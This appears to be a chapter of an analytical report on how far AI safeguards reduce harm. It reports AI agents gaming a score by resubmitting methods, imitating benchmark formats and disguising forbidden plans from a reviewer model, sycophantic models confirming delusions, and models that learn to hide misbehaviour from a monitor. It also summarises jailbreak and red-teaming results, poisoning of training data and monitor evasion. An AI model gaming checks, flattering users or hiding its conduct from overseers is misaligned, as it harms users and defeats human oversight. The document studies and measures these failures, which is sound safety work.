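Most public evidence about σ comes from testers who act as attackers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, summarises two years of such work. By then, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

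The same work shows large improvements in safeguards. The Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The comparison covers only two systems, so luck may account for some of the difference. The Institute also warns that a model that complies isn't necessarily dangerous, since its answers may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

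Protection also varies greatly between kinds of request. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. He attributed the gap to companies' investment in protecting a few categories. The UK AI Security Institute says that a category with few honest uses may be easier to defend, because a strict filter interferes less with legitimate work. For both reasons, fraudulent letters are likely to be among the less protected requests.

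More capable models aren't necessarily better at resisting attacks. Using data from a public attack competition, the Institute found that models' scores on a test of general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they withstood attacks. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. This is fairly encouraging for tractability, because a company can decide to put more effort into its safeguards.

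### What a well-funded filter achieves

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Earlier versions checked the user's prompt and the model's answer separately. The newer ones check them together, since an answer can look harmless without the question.

The final version works in two stages. While the model writes, a simple formula called a linear probe computes a suspicion score from the model's internal activity. This adds almost no computation, because the model has already done most of it. If the score is high enough, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two results. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system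 flagged 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic also invited people to attack each version by finding a single strategy that would get the model to answer eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the earlier version |
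|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Prompt and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one second | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe first, then both combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They took 30 hours to find the one vulnerability, and none of their strategies produced answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail.

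The saving in compute is large and well supported. The improvement in resistance is less certain because it rests on so few vulnerabilities. At the rate of the earliest version in the table, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would still have produced one or none about 12% of the time by chance. These numbers don't show that the final version resists attacks better than the two before it, and it refuses slightly more real traffic than they do. The refusal rates don't show how many of the refused requests were legitimate.

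Results like these also depend on who is attacking. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. A σ measured with one group of attackers may be much too low for another.

A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 while it answered a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. If this always happened, an attacker who got past the safeguards would get poor help, and λ would be lower than it looks.

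But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later reported an automated attack without this drawback. The attack got between 92% and 100% of its queries past Anthropic's deployed classifier on three protected models and reduced their capabilities by less than 5%. The test used only 25 harmful biology prompts, but a success rate that high is unlikely to be an accident of the sample. The result suggests that the classifiers are a serious obstacle to a person writing prompts by hand, but a much smaller one to an attacker with money and technical skill.

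### Static and adaptive tests in 2026

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, compared how well four companies' models withstood 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers tested requests in five areas of harm: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

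The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 expert attacks, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set included any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The cost for the other two models would be above $14,200, according to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

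Many jailbreaks could remain undiscovered even after a result of zero. If 0.3% of all possible attacks of this kind worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at over 100 million, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000. The scoring software also missed nearly a quarter of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, so it probably undercounted successes against individual requests.

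A more important limitation is that all of these attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them on every model and request would have cost too much, though they acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran automated attacks, some of them adaptive, on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and a panel of three AI judges checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's refusals.

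FAR.AI's tests also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8. The two results are consistent, because an attack can succeed on some requests without being universal. But a customer who saw only the result for universal jailbreaks might think that nobody could get harmful help from the model.

In FAR.AI's tests, expert attacks found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 but none in the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Progress against one kind of misuse evidently doesn't always carry over to others.

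### Seventeen safeguards and their weaknesses

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews 17 technical safeguards and lists a benefit and at least one limitation for each. Only some of these limitations depend on an adversary.

Some safeguards work well until someone attacks them. Bengio and colleagues call content filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks. Watermarks, hidden patterns that identify AI-generated material, help investigators until someone removes or forges them. Training a model on examples of jailbreaks makes it more resistant, but developers can only train against failures they have examples of, and attackers keep finding new ones.

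Other safeguards have faults that occur even without an adversary. People who supervise an AI system tend to trust it too much and can't always keep up with it. A sandbox prevents an agent from doing damage outside, but also from doing useful work there. Developers who filter dangerous material out of training data misclassify some documents, especially in very large datasets. Engineers can measure these faults in ordinary operation, and the faults don't change in response to being measured.

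Every safeguard fails sometimes, so Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers may need several layers, an approach called defence-in-depth. If three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, only one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. But an adaptive attacker looks for requests that all three miss. If the developer trained the filters on similar examples, they may miss the same requests, and the third filter might add very little protection.

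Layers that work in different ways should therefore help more than copies of the same layer. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence for this in Anthropic's system. The probe and the separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks.

The evidence from actual use is much thinner. Bengio and colleagues say that little is known about how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI, partly because companies differ widely in how much they disclose. Tests can estimate σ for a particular group of attackers but can't supply α, so a red team's results alone aren't enough to calculate T.

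Researchers also disagree about whether attackers or defenders are gaining ground. An earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites some evidence that getting around safeguards is taking less effort relative to building them. For example, 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can be enough to plant a hidden fault. The UK AI Security Institute's figures suggest that defenders are gaining, but they cover only requests typed into a protected chatbot. Attackers could be getting better at corrupting training data even as protected chatbots become harder to misuse.

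The update also reports that attackers who used prompts designed to override a model's safeguards succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. A company could therefore report either 7% or 50% for the same model, depending on whether it measured success per attempt or over ten attempts.

### When training does the searching

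An AI system can adapt to a safeguard even if no person is attacking it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour. Bengio and colleagues call this monitoring an effective way to find flaws in a model's reasoning. But they warn that if developers train a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, the model can learn misleading behaviour.

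Training is itself a search for whatever scores better. If the monitor's verdict is part of the score, the model can raise its score either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't recognise, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. This can happen without any intent to deceive, just as the agents in OpenAI's July test didn't need any hostility toward Hugging Face to act as they did.

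So a harm that AI causes by itself can also have something like an adversary. Here the developer can keep the monitor's verdicts out of training and use them only for detection, a remedy that isn't available against fraudsters. This takes some discipline, because the obvious thing to do is to train away every fault the monitor finds.

### Raising the cost of an attack

People who agree on this evidence can still disagree about whether the safeguards are working. Some think a safeguard succeeds if it makes attacks slower and more expensive, while others think a single bypass defeats its purpose.

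The UK AI Security Institute takes the first view, with some caution. It doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because a given level of capability becomes cheaper to build every year. But strong safeguards on the best models can delay the point at which a dangerous capability is cheap and widely available. This delay, or "adaptation buffer", is useful only if software companies use it to repair weaknesses and governments use it to prepare.

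How much a higher cost deters people depends on what they stand to gain. At a hypothetical £100 an hour for an expert's time, the 10-minute jailbreak costs about £17 and the seven-hour one £700. A bored teenager would probably give up at £700, but a gang that expects to take £1,000,000 from pensioners would not. Even $14,200, FAR.AI's lower limit for its two strongest models, is a small expense for a government.

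The case for the second view depends on how much harm one success does. Suppose every attacker would succeed without a safeguard, and the safeguard stops all but the skilled 5%. If each success harms a different victim, as with fraudulent letters, the safeguard prevents 95% of the harm and T is 0.95, whether there are 20 attackers or 20,000. The remaining 5% may still be a lot of money, but one successful fraudster doesn't make the filter pointless.

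When the first successful attack does all the damage, as it might with a pathogen that spreads around the world, the safeguard helps only if none of the attackers is skilled. If one attacker in twenty is skilled, the chance that none of n attackers is skilled is 0.95^n. T equals this chance, and the table gives its values for this kind of harm.

| People who try | One in 20 is skilled | One in 1,000 is skilled |
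|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.995 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

Suppose one in twenty attackers is skilled enough to bypass a safeguard. With 50 attackers, at least one bypass is nearly certain, so the safeguard does little good. With only five, the same safeguard prevents about three-quarters of the expected harm, even though one success would still be a catastrophe. A harm's severity alone therefore doesn't make an imperfect safeguard useless. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, and most of them are probably not experts in jailbreaking.

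The calculation leaves out cooperation between attackers. A skilled attacker can publish a jailbreak for unskilled ones to copy. The UK AI Security Institute's 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public. The harm prevented then depends on how quickly the company finds and blocks the jailbreak. A fraud ring needs a working jailbreak for months, so a fix within a day prevents most of the harm. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need it for only an afternoon, and the company can't take the instructions back.

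Developers have begun to rate jailbreaks by what they allow a model to do. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a first framework for measuring the severity of jailbreaks that bypass a model's cybersecurity safeguards. The danger depends on what the model can do without its restrictions, and a model connected to other systems can do more than a simple chatbot.

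For computer attacks, λ appears to be growing quickly. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke through a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute had spent five months building as its hardest test. One of the models, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed just over five hours. The result indicates what a successful jailbreak could release, but it doesn't show what a criminal could do to a real company with the public version, because the network had no human defenders and the models had no safeguards. If λ doubles, a developer has to halve σ to keep the bound on expected loss the same.

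## Harms with no adversary: errors, flattery and unsafe advice

When nobody is trying to get past a safeguard, a fix that works this month should still work next year. Shah and colleagues rely on this when they claim that standard safety engineering can drastically reduce risk in such cases. The claim depends on engineers being able to find a failure by sampling, measure it and fix it, and on the fix still working once people use the system.

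Drug doses come close to meeting these conditions, but flattery doesn't, because a user may enjoy a chatbot that agrees with everything even as it does them real damage. Shah and colleagues made their claim only about mistakes and would probably count a learned habit of flattery as misalignment, so the difficulty of fixing flattery doesn't refute them. Still, it means a harm can be hard to fix even when nobody is attacking the system.

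Testers can miss a harm simply because it is rare. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 1,300, a tester who reads 1,000 random conversations has a 46% chance of seeing none. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester has to read about 3,900 conversations, and still has to recognise the dangerous reply.

### Why chatbots guess

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them OpenAI researchers, give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

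They trace such errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn spelling this way, because spelling follows patterns that recur in millions of sentences. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting errors by turning the model into a classifier, which accepts a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. If m is the share of statements that this classifier gets wrong, the model's own error rate is at least

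2m − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration in the model's probabilities and is usually small after pretraining. If the classifier does no better than chance on unfamiliar birthdays, m is 0.5 and nearly every such date the model states will be wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

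Other errors disappear when models improve. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spells out the word and correctly counts one. Shah and colleagues propose more capable models as one remedy for mistakes, which works for counting letters but not for recalling a birthday that the model never learned.

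Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, and the reward model, a program trained to predict their ratings and then used to guide training, picks up the same preference.

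The effect on drug doses could be serious. Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 dosing questions. Its confidence is 99% on 800 of them and 60% on the other 200, and these levels are accurate. If it always answers, it gets 912 right and 88 wrong. If it says "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below 90%, it gets 792 right and only 8 wrong. Abstaining prevents about 91% of the errors, so T is 0.91 if each wrong dose does the same harm. But a benchmark that counts only right answers would score the chatbot 79% when it abstains and 91% when it always answers.

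Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each test question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so the reckless chatbot scores 912 − 88 × 9 = 120 and the cautious one scores 792 − 8 × 9 = 720. The same arithmetic would have removed the incentive to cheat in OpenAI's July test.

Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in the benchmarks that companies already compete on, because an extra hallucination test would have little influence while a dozen others reward guessing. Changing those benchmarks takes agreement among many organisations. A single developer can penalise wrong answers in its own training, but it may then fall in public rankings. The proposal is an argument about incentives, and they don't train a model to test it. It also hinders legitimate use, since 120 of the parents who now hear "I don't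 know" would otherwise have received the right dose. A drug reference can answer many of their questions, but the incentive to guess remains where it has no entry.

### An update that users liked

The conditions held much less well when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing people ahead of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

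OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although some of its researchers were working on related problems, and it chose to give the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns. The company's first explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

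The A/B test counted approval as success, so worse flattery could make the update look better, and testing on more users would not have helped. Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it was able to respond quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Nobody was trying to get around the repair. But OpenAI had reverted to an older model, which is easier than removing the flattery from the new one, and it could do so only because it noticed the problem within days. It has since added sycophancy tests and says it will block a release over such behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

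### Replies to people in distress

Six months later, OpenAI published figures on a related but more dangerous problem than flattery, in which a chatbot reinforces a delusion or responds badly to someone who is thinking about suicide. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 that more than 170 clinicians helped prepare. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, trained the model on them, and measured the results in three ways.

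| Subject of the conversation | Estimated fall in bad replies, real traffic | Replies that met the policy in hard tests, before and after | Fall in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

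All three measures improved on every subject, which is good evidence that the replies got better, but the size of the improvement differed between graders. In the automated tests on psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while clinicians found a reduction of only 39%. The two comparisons used different older models, so the grading may explain only part of this gap. Clinicians also disagreed with each other, reaching the same verdict 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two verdicts at random.

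OpenAI designed its hard tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and says that error rates on them don't represent average traffic. Such tests are good for checking whether a developer has fixed known faults, but are less likely to find faults that first appear in a new model.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at about that time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI published the percentage fall in bad replies but not the rate before or after, so outsiders can't calculate how many of these people still got a bad reply.

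A bad reply is also distinct from the harm, since someone may come to harm after a reply that met the policy or ignore one that broke it. T requires the change in deaths, injuries and breakdowns, which the company can't see from a chat. OpenAI reports that a California court has combined several mental-health lawsuits involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, which may reveal more about what happened to people after their chats.

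Danger can also build up over several conversations. A question about medicines may look ordinary unless the chatbot has access to what the same person wrote days earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier warning signs and that ChatGPT consults only when a serious concern arises. In internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which removes a third of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three-quarters.

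The notes also raise a privacy problem, because they describe people in crisis. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain errors about those people.

### How often chatbots confirm delusions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two academic groups, looked for such harms in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, replaces their moral judgment, or leads them to act against their own values.

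About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In these, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. Flattering agreement was the most common mechanism, and outright invention was rare. In some long exchanges, Claude wrote "CONFIRMED" when users presented glitches and coincidences as proof that intelligence agencies were following them.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily that could distort a user's beliefs. MIRI cites that number as evidence of an outbreak of AI-caused psychosis, which goes further than the study does. The 100 million is an assumption, the rate comes from Claude alone, and the study did not count people who became psychotic. In 0.048% of conversations, it found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended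 relationships or sent confrontational messages.

The true rates could be higher or lower. Over 95% of the AI classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from none to severe. Because "severe" ratings are rare, errors of one level could greatly change their measured rate. The data may also miss some harms because the researchers saw each conversation separately, and someone who acts on bad advice and regrets it a month later may never tell Claude.

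Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where people had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but above average where people had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Training a model on ratings like these would therefore reward harmful responses.

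Developers usually train on a preference model, a kind of reward model, instead of raw ratings. To test whether this helps, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that tended to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among those picked hardly changed as the samples grew, so the preference model did not consistently select against them, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The prompts were artificial, so the result may not carry over fully to real conversations.

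In the conversations that distorted beliefs, users mostly sought confirmation and built on whatever Claude agreed to, so the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. A person who repeatedly asks whether the neighbours are spying means no harm, but puts pressure on a safeguard much as a fraudster does, and so is more like an adversary than the parent with the dosing question is. A safeguard that works the first time this person asks may fail by the fiftieth.

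### Grok's unwanted character

Unlike a single wrong dose, a bad character can affect a chatbot's answers on every subject. xAI said it wanted Grok to be "truth-seeking". MIRI recounts that after Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, Musk admitted it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". This suggests that users provoked some of the posts, so the episode isn't a pure case of harm without an adversary. But Grok also sometimes answered as though it were Musk, which xAI didn't want either, and a safeguard against provocation would not have prevented that.

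xAI's difficulty began with measurement. A drug reference lists the correct doses, but no list exists of all the characters that a chatbot might adopt, so a tester can look only for those that somebody has thought of. Correction was difficult too. xAI's eventual rule against looking up past statements by Musk, xAI or Grok blocks one route to one kind of bad answer, and may well work for that. But OpenAI could go back to a version of GPT-4o without the fault, while a company whose trouble lies in the underlying model, as Musk thought Grok's did, may have no such version to restore.

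### Repairs by automated researchers

When researchers can measure a behaviour, they can now leave much of the repair to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten failures: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, concealed uncertainty, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a goal is scored), jailbreaks and prompt injection.

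For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents then shared what they had learned and tried again. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

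They scored each benchmark by the share of the gap to a perfect result that training had closed:

(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that improves from 60% to 94% on a test eliminates 34 of its 40 percentage points of failure, or 85%. This calculation applies the formula for T to test failures instead of harm, so a large reduction in failures shows a high T only if the test is a good proxy for the harm.

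Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Most of the methods for other failures also used text the model had produced, so the repairs didn't need a better model to imitate. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't been told about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help.

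Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average search of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human ideas averaged 20%. The best human idea did much better than that average, and Anthropic puts the agents' lead over it at only 20%.

The contest was also uneven. Each person had up to eight hours to submit an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the agents' score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The better-supported conclusion is that agents make it practical to try 150 methods where a person might try three, because an agent's computing costs about $4 an hour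 and the researchers received $150.

In another experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, they closed 65% of the gap on simulated conversations that probe for bad behaviour. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, closed 72%.

These results support Shah and colleagues' claim for failures that someone has already defined and learned to measure. The title of the blog post *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* omits this condition, but the full paper's title includes it. For jailbreaks and prompt injection, benchmarks that use prepared attacks are weak evidence about people who adapt their attacks.

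Even without an attacker, a benchmark is only a measurable stand-in for what people care about. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Chen and colleagues therefore used several, and gave a method a combined score of zero unless it improved every one. They didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model might go through. They also point out that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and finding those would take much more computing time than a search that uses hundreds of half-hour trials.

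Repairs can also interfere with each other. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant details of a prompt change, can entrench bad tendencies the model already has. For Opus 4.8, they therefore had the agents work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse or made the model refuse more harmless requests. These checks protect only the behaviours they test, so a repair could damage another behaviour without anyone knowing.

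Some research has no benchmark, so people have to judge whether it is right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automating such research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developer would then release an unsafe model, confident that it was safe. This could happen even if the AI systems doing the research weren't trying to sabotage anything.

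### Training against a detector

Shah and colleagues caution against counting a detector's output towards a model's training score, because training can then have the same effect as an adversary.

An invented example shows how much harm the detector could then miss. A model gives 100 harmful replies in every 10,000, and a detector flags 80 of them but misses the other 20 because they are too subtle. The developer penalises flagged replies in training until the detector flags only 4 in every 10,000.

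| Result of the training | Harmful replies per 10,000 | Flagged | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of harmful reply become rarer | 5 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Only the obvious kinds become rarer | 24 | 4 | 0.76 |
| Subtle replies replace the obvious ones | 100 | 4 | 0 |

In each case, the developer sees flags fall from 80 to 4 and would calculate a T of 0.95. In the last row, the harm hasn't changed, and the detector has become nearly useless.

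OpenAI's mental-health figures carry some of this risk, because the company used the same guides to train ChatGPT and to grade it. A model could learn to use the recommended phrases without responding any better to the person. The clinicians' ratings are a useful check, and they also showed an improvement, though a smaller one.

Keeping a detector out of training helps only if it also stays out of later choices. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents but used its scores to choose which leading methods to test further, so the benchmark became part of the selection for those methods. They kept the simulated conversations separate for the final test. A developer who keeps revising a model until it passes the final test has made that test part of the selection as well, and needs a new one. On the larger models, where the simulated conversations did guide the search, Chen and colleagues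 rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested, because such a model could improve its score by behaving well only in tests.

The agents that looked for repairs also adapted to the safeguards around them. Another AI model read their code before each run and refused methods that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), some of which involved more than one kind. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Among the cheating attempts, only resubmissions ever reached the top three, and none became a method that the study reported. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends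 to write such plans into its reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

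## Where a harm can be stopped, and whether the actor can go elsewhere

If a developer corrects the drug doses a chatbot gives, parents won't go looking for a wrong dose elsewhere. But a fraudster who can't get a letter from one chatbot will try another, so the effect of the first chatbot's filter depends partly on things its developer doesn't control, such as other companies' models and whether the bank holds the payment.

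### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell use the term Misuse Chain for the steps that lead from a malicious person to a harm. The person first needs certain capabilities, only some of which come from AI. They then carry out the misuse, which causes harm, and afterwards other people can respond. For example, a fraudster might use AI to write letters, but also needs pensioners' addresses and a bank account to receive the money. A pensioner then has to believe the letter and pay, and the police may later find the fraudster.

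People can intervene at each stage. An influence campaign on social media needs accounts that look authentic, so a platform can demand identification or charge a small fee, whether a person or an AI wrote the posts. A response to one misuse can also make the next one harder. In 2019, a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student told them how the comments were written. Partly because of this, the US government's comment portal now has security measures such as CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to distinguish people from software. Some early measures work mainly by helping later ones. If a company logs what its image generator produces, the police can trace a picture to an account, and honest users hardly notice.

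Although Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer later measures, they think a restriction on the capability itself is more likely to be justified under three conditions:

- Measures at other stages don't work well enough. Defending a city against a nuclear weapon is very difficult, so governments try to limit who can get one.
- The potential harm is large, either in absolute terms or compared with the benefits. Software designed to strip the watermarks from AI-generated images probably does more harm than good, so losing it altogether would be no great cost.
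- Someone can design a restriction that hardly affects legitimate use.

Fraudulent letters don't meet the third condition, because a developer can't separate them from honest ones. They also only weakly meet the first, since banks and email providers can step in later. Help with a biological weapon could meet all three.

### The arithmetic of displacement

Suppose a safeguard blocks a share b of a harm, and people achieve a share d of what it blocked by some other means. The harm then falls by

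b × (1 − d)

If b is 80% and d is 40%, the harm falls by 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, although the company's own records would show a fall of 80%. The formula also gives the T of 0.3 in the hypothetical fraud ring example. Once the ring had adapted, the filter blocked half of the losses, but 40% of that half came back elsewhere, so the harm fell by 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

In the formula, d is the share of blocked actors who succeed elsewhere, not the share who try. If 80% of the blocked fraudsters try another tool and half of those succeed, d is 40%. Lowering d can reduce harm more than improving the filter does. Starting from the 48% reduction, a filter that blocks 95% would raise the reduction to 57%, while cutting d from 40% to 10% would raise it to 72%. But a developer can only improve its own filter, because d depends on what everyone else offers.

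It also depends on the task. Someone who wants a phishing email has many substitutes, including writing it himself. For a task that only the best model can do, d is close to zero until another model can do it too.

### What the model adds

Displacement concerns what people do after a safeguard blocks them. The baseline is how much of the harm would happen even if the model didn't exist. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

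Suppose, again with invented figures, that fraud by letter cost pensioners £700,000 a year before chatbots and costs £1,000,000 now. The marginal risk is £300,000, so no safeguard on the chatbots, not even switching them off, can get T above 0.3. The displacement formula gives the same answer. Switching them off blocks everything, so b is 1, but £700,000 of the fraud returns through older methods, so d is 70%.

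Narayanan and Kapoor apply this kind of reasoning to biological weapons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect terrorists to find some use for language models, but argue that this makes bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is widely available online. Whether they are right depends on how much more a model helps than a search engine does, which researchers can measure.

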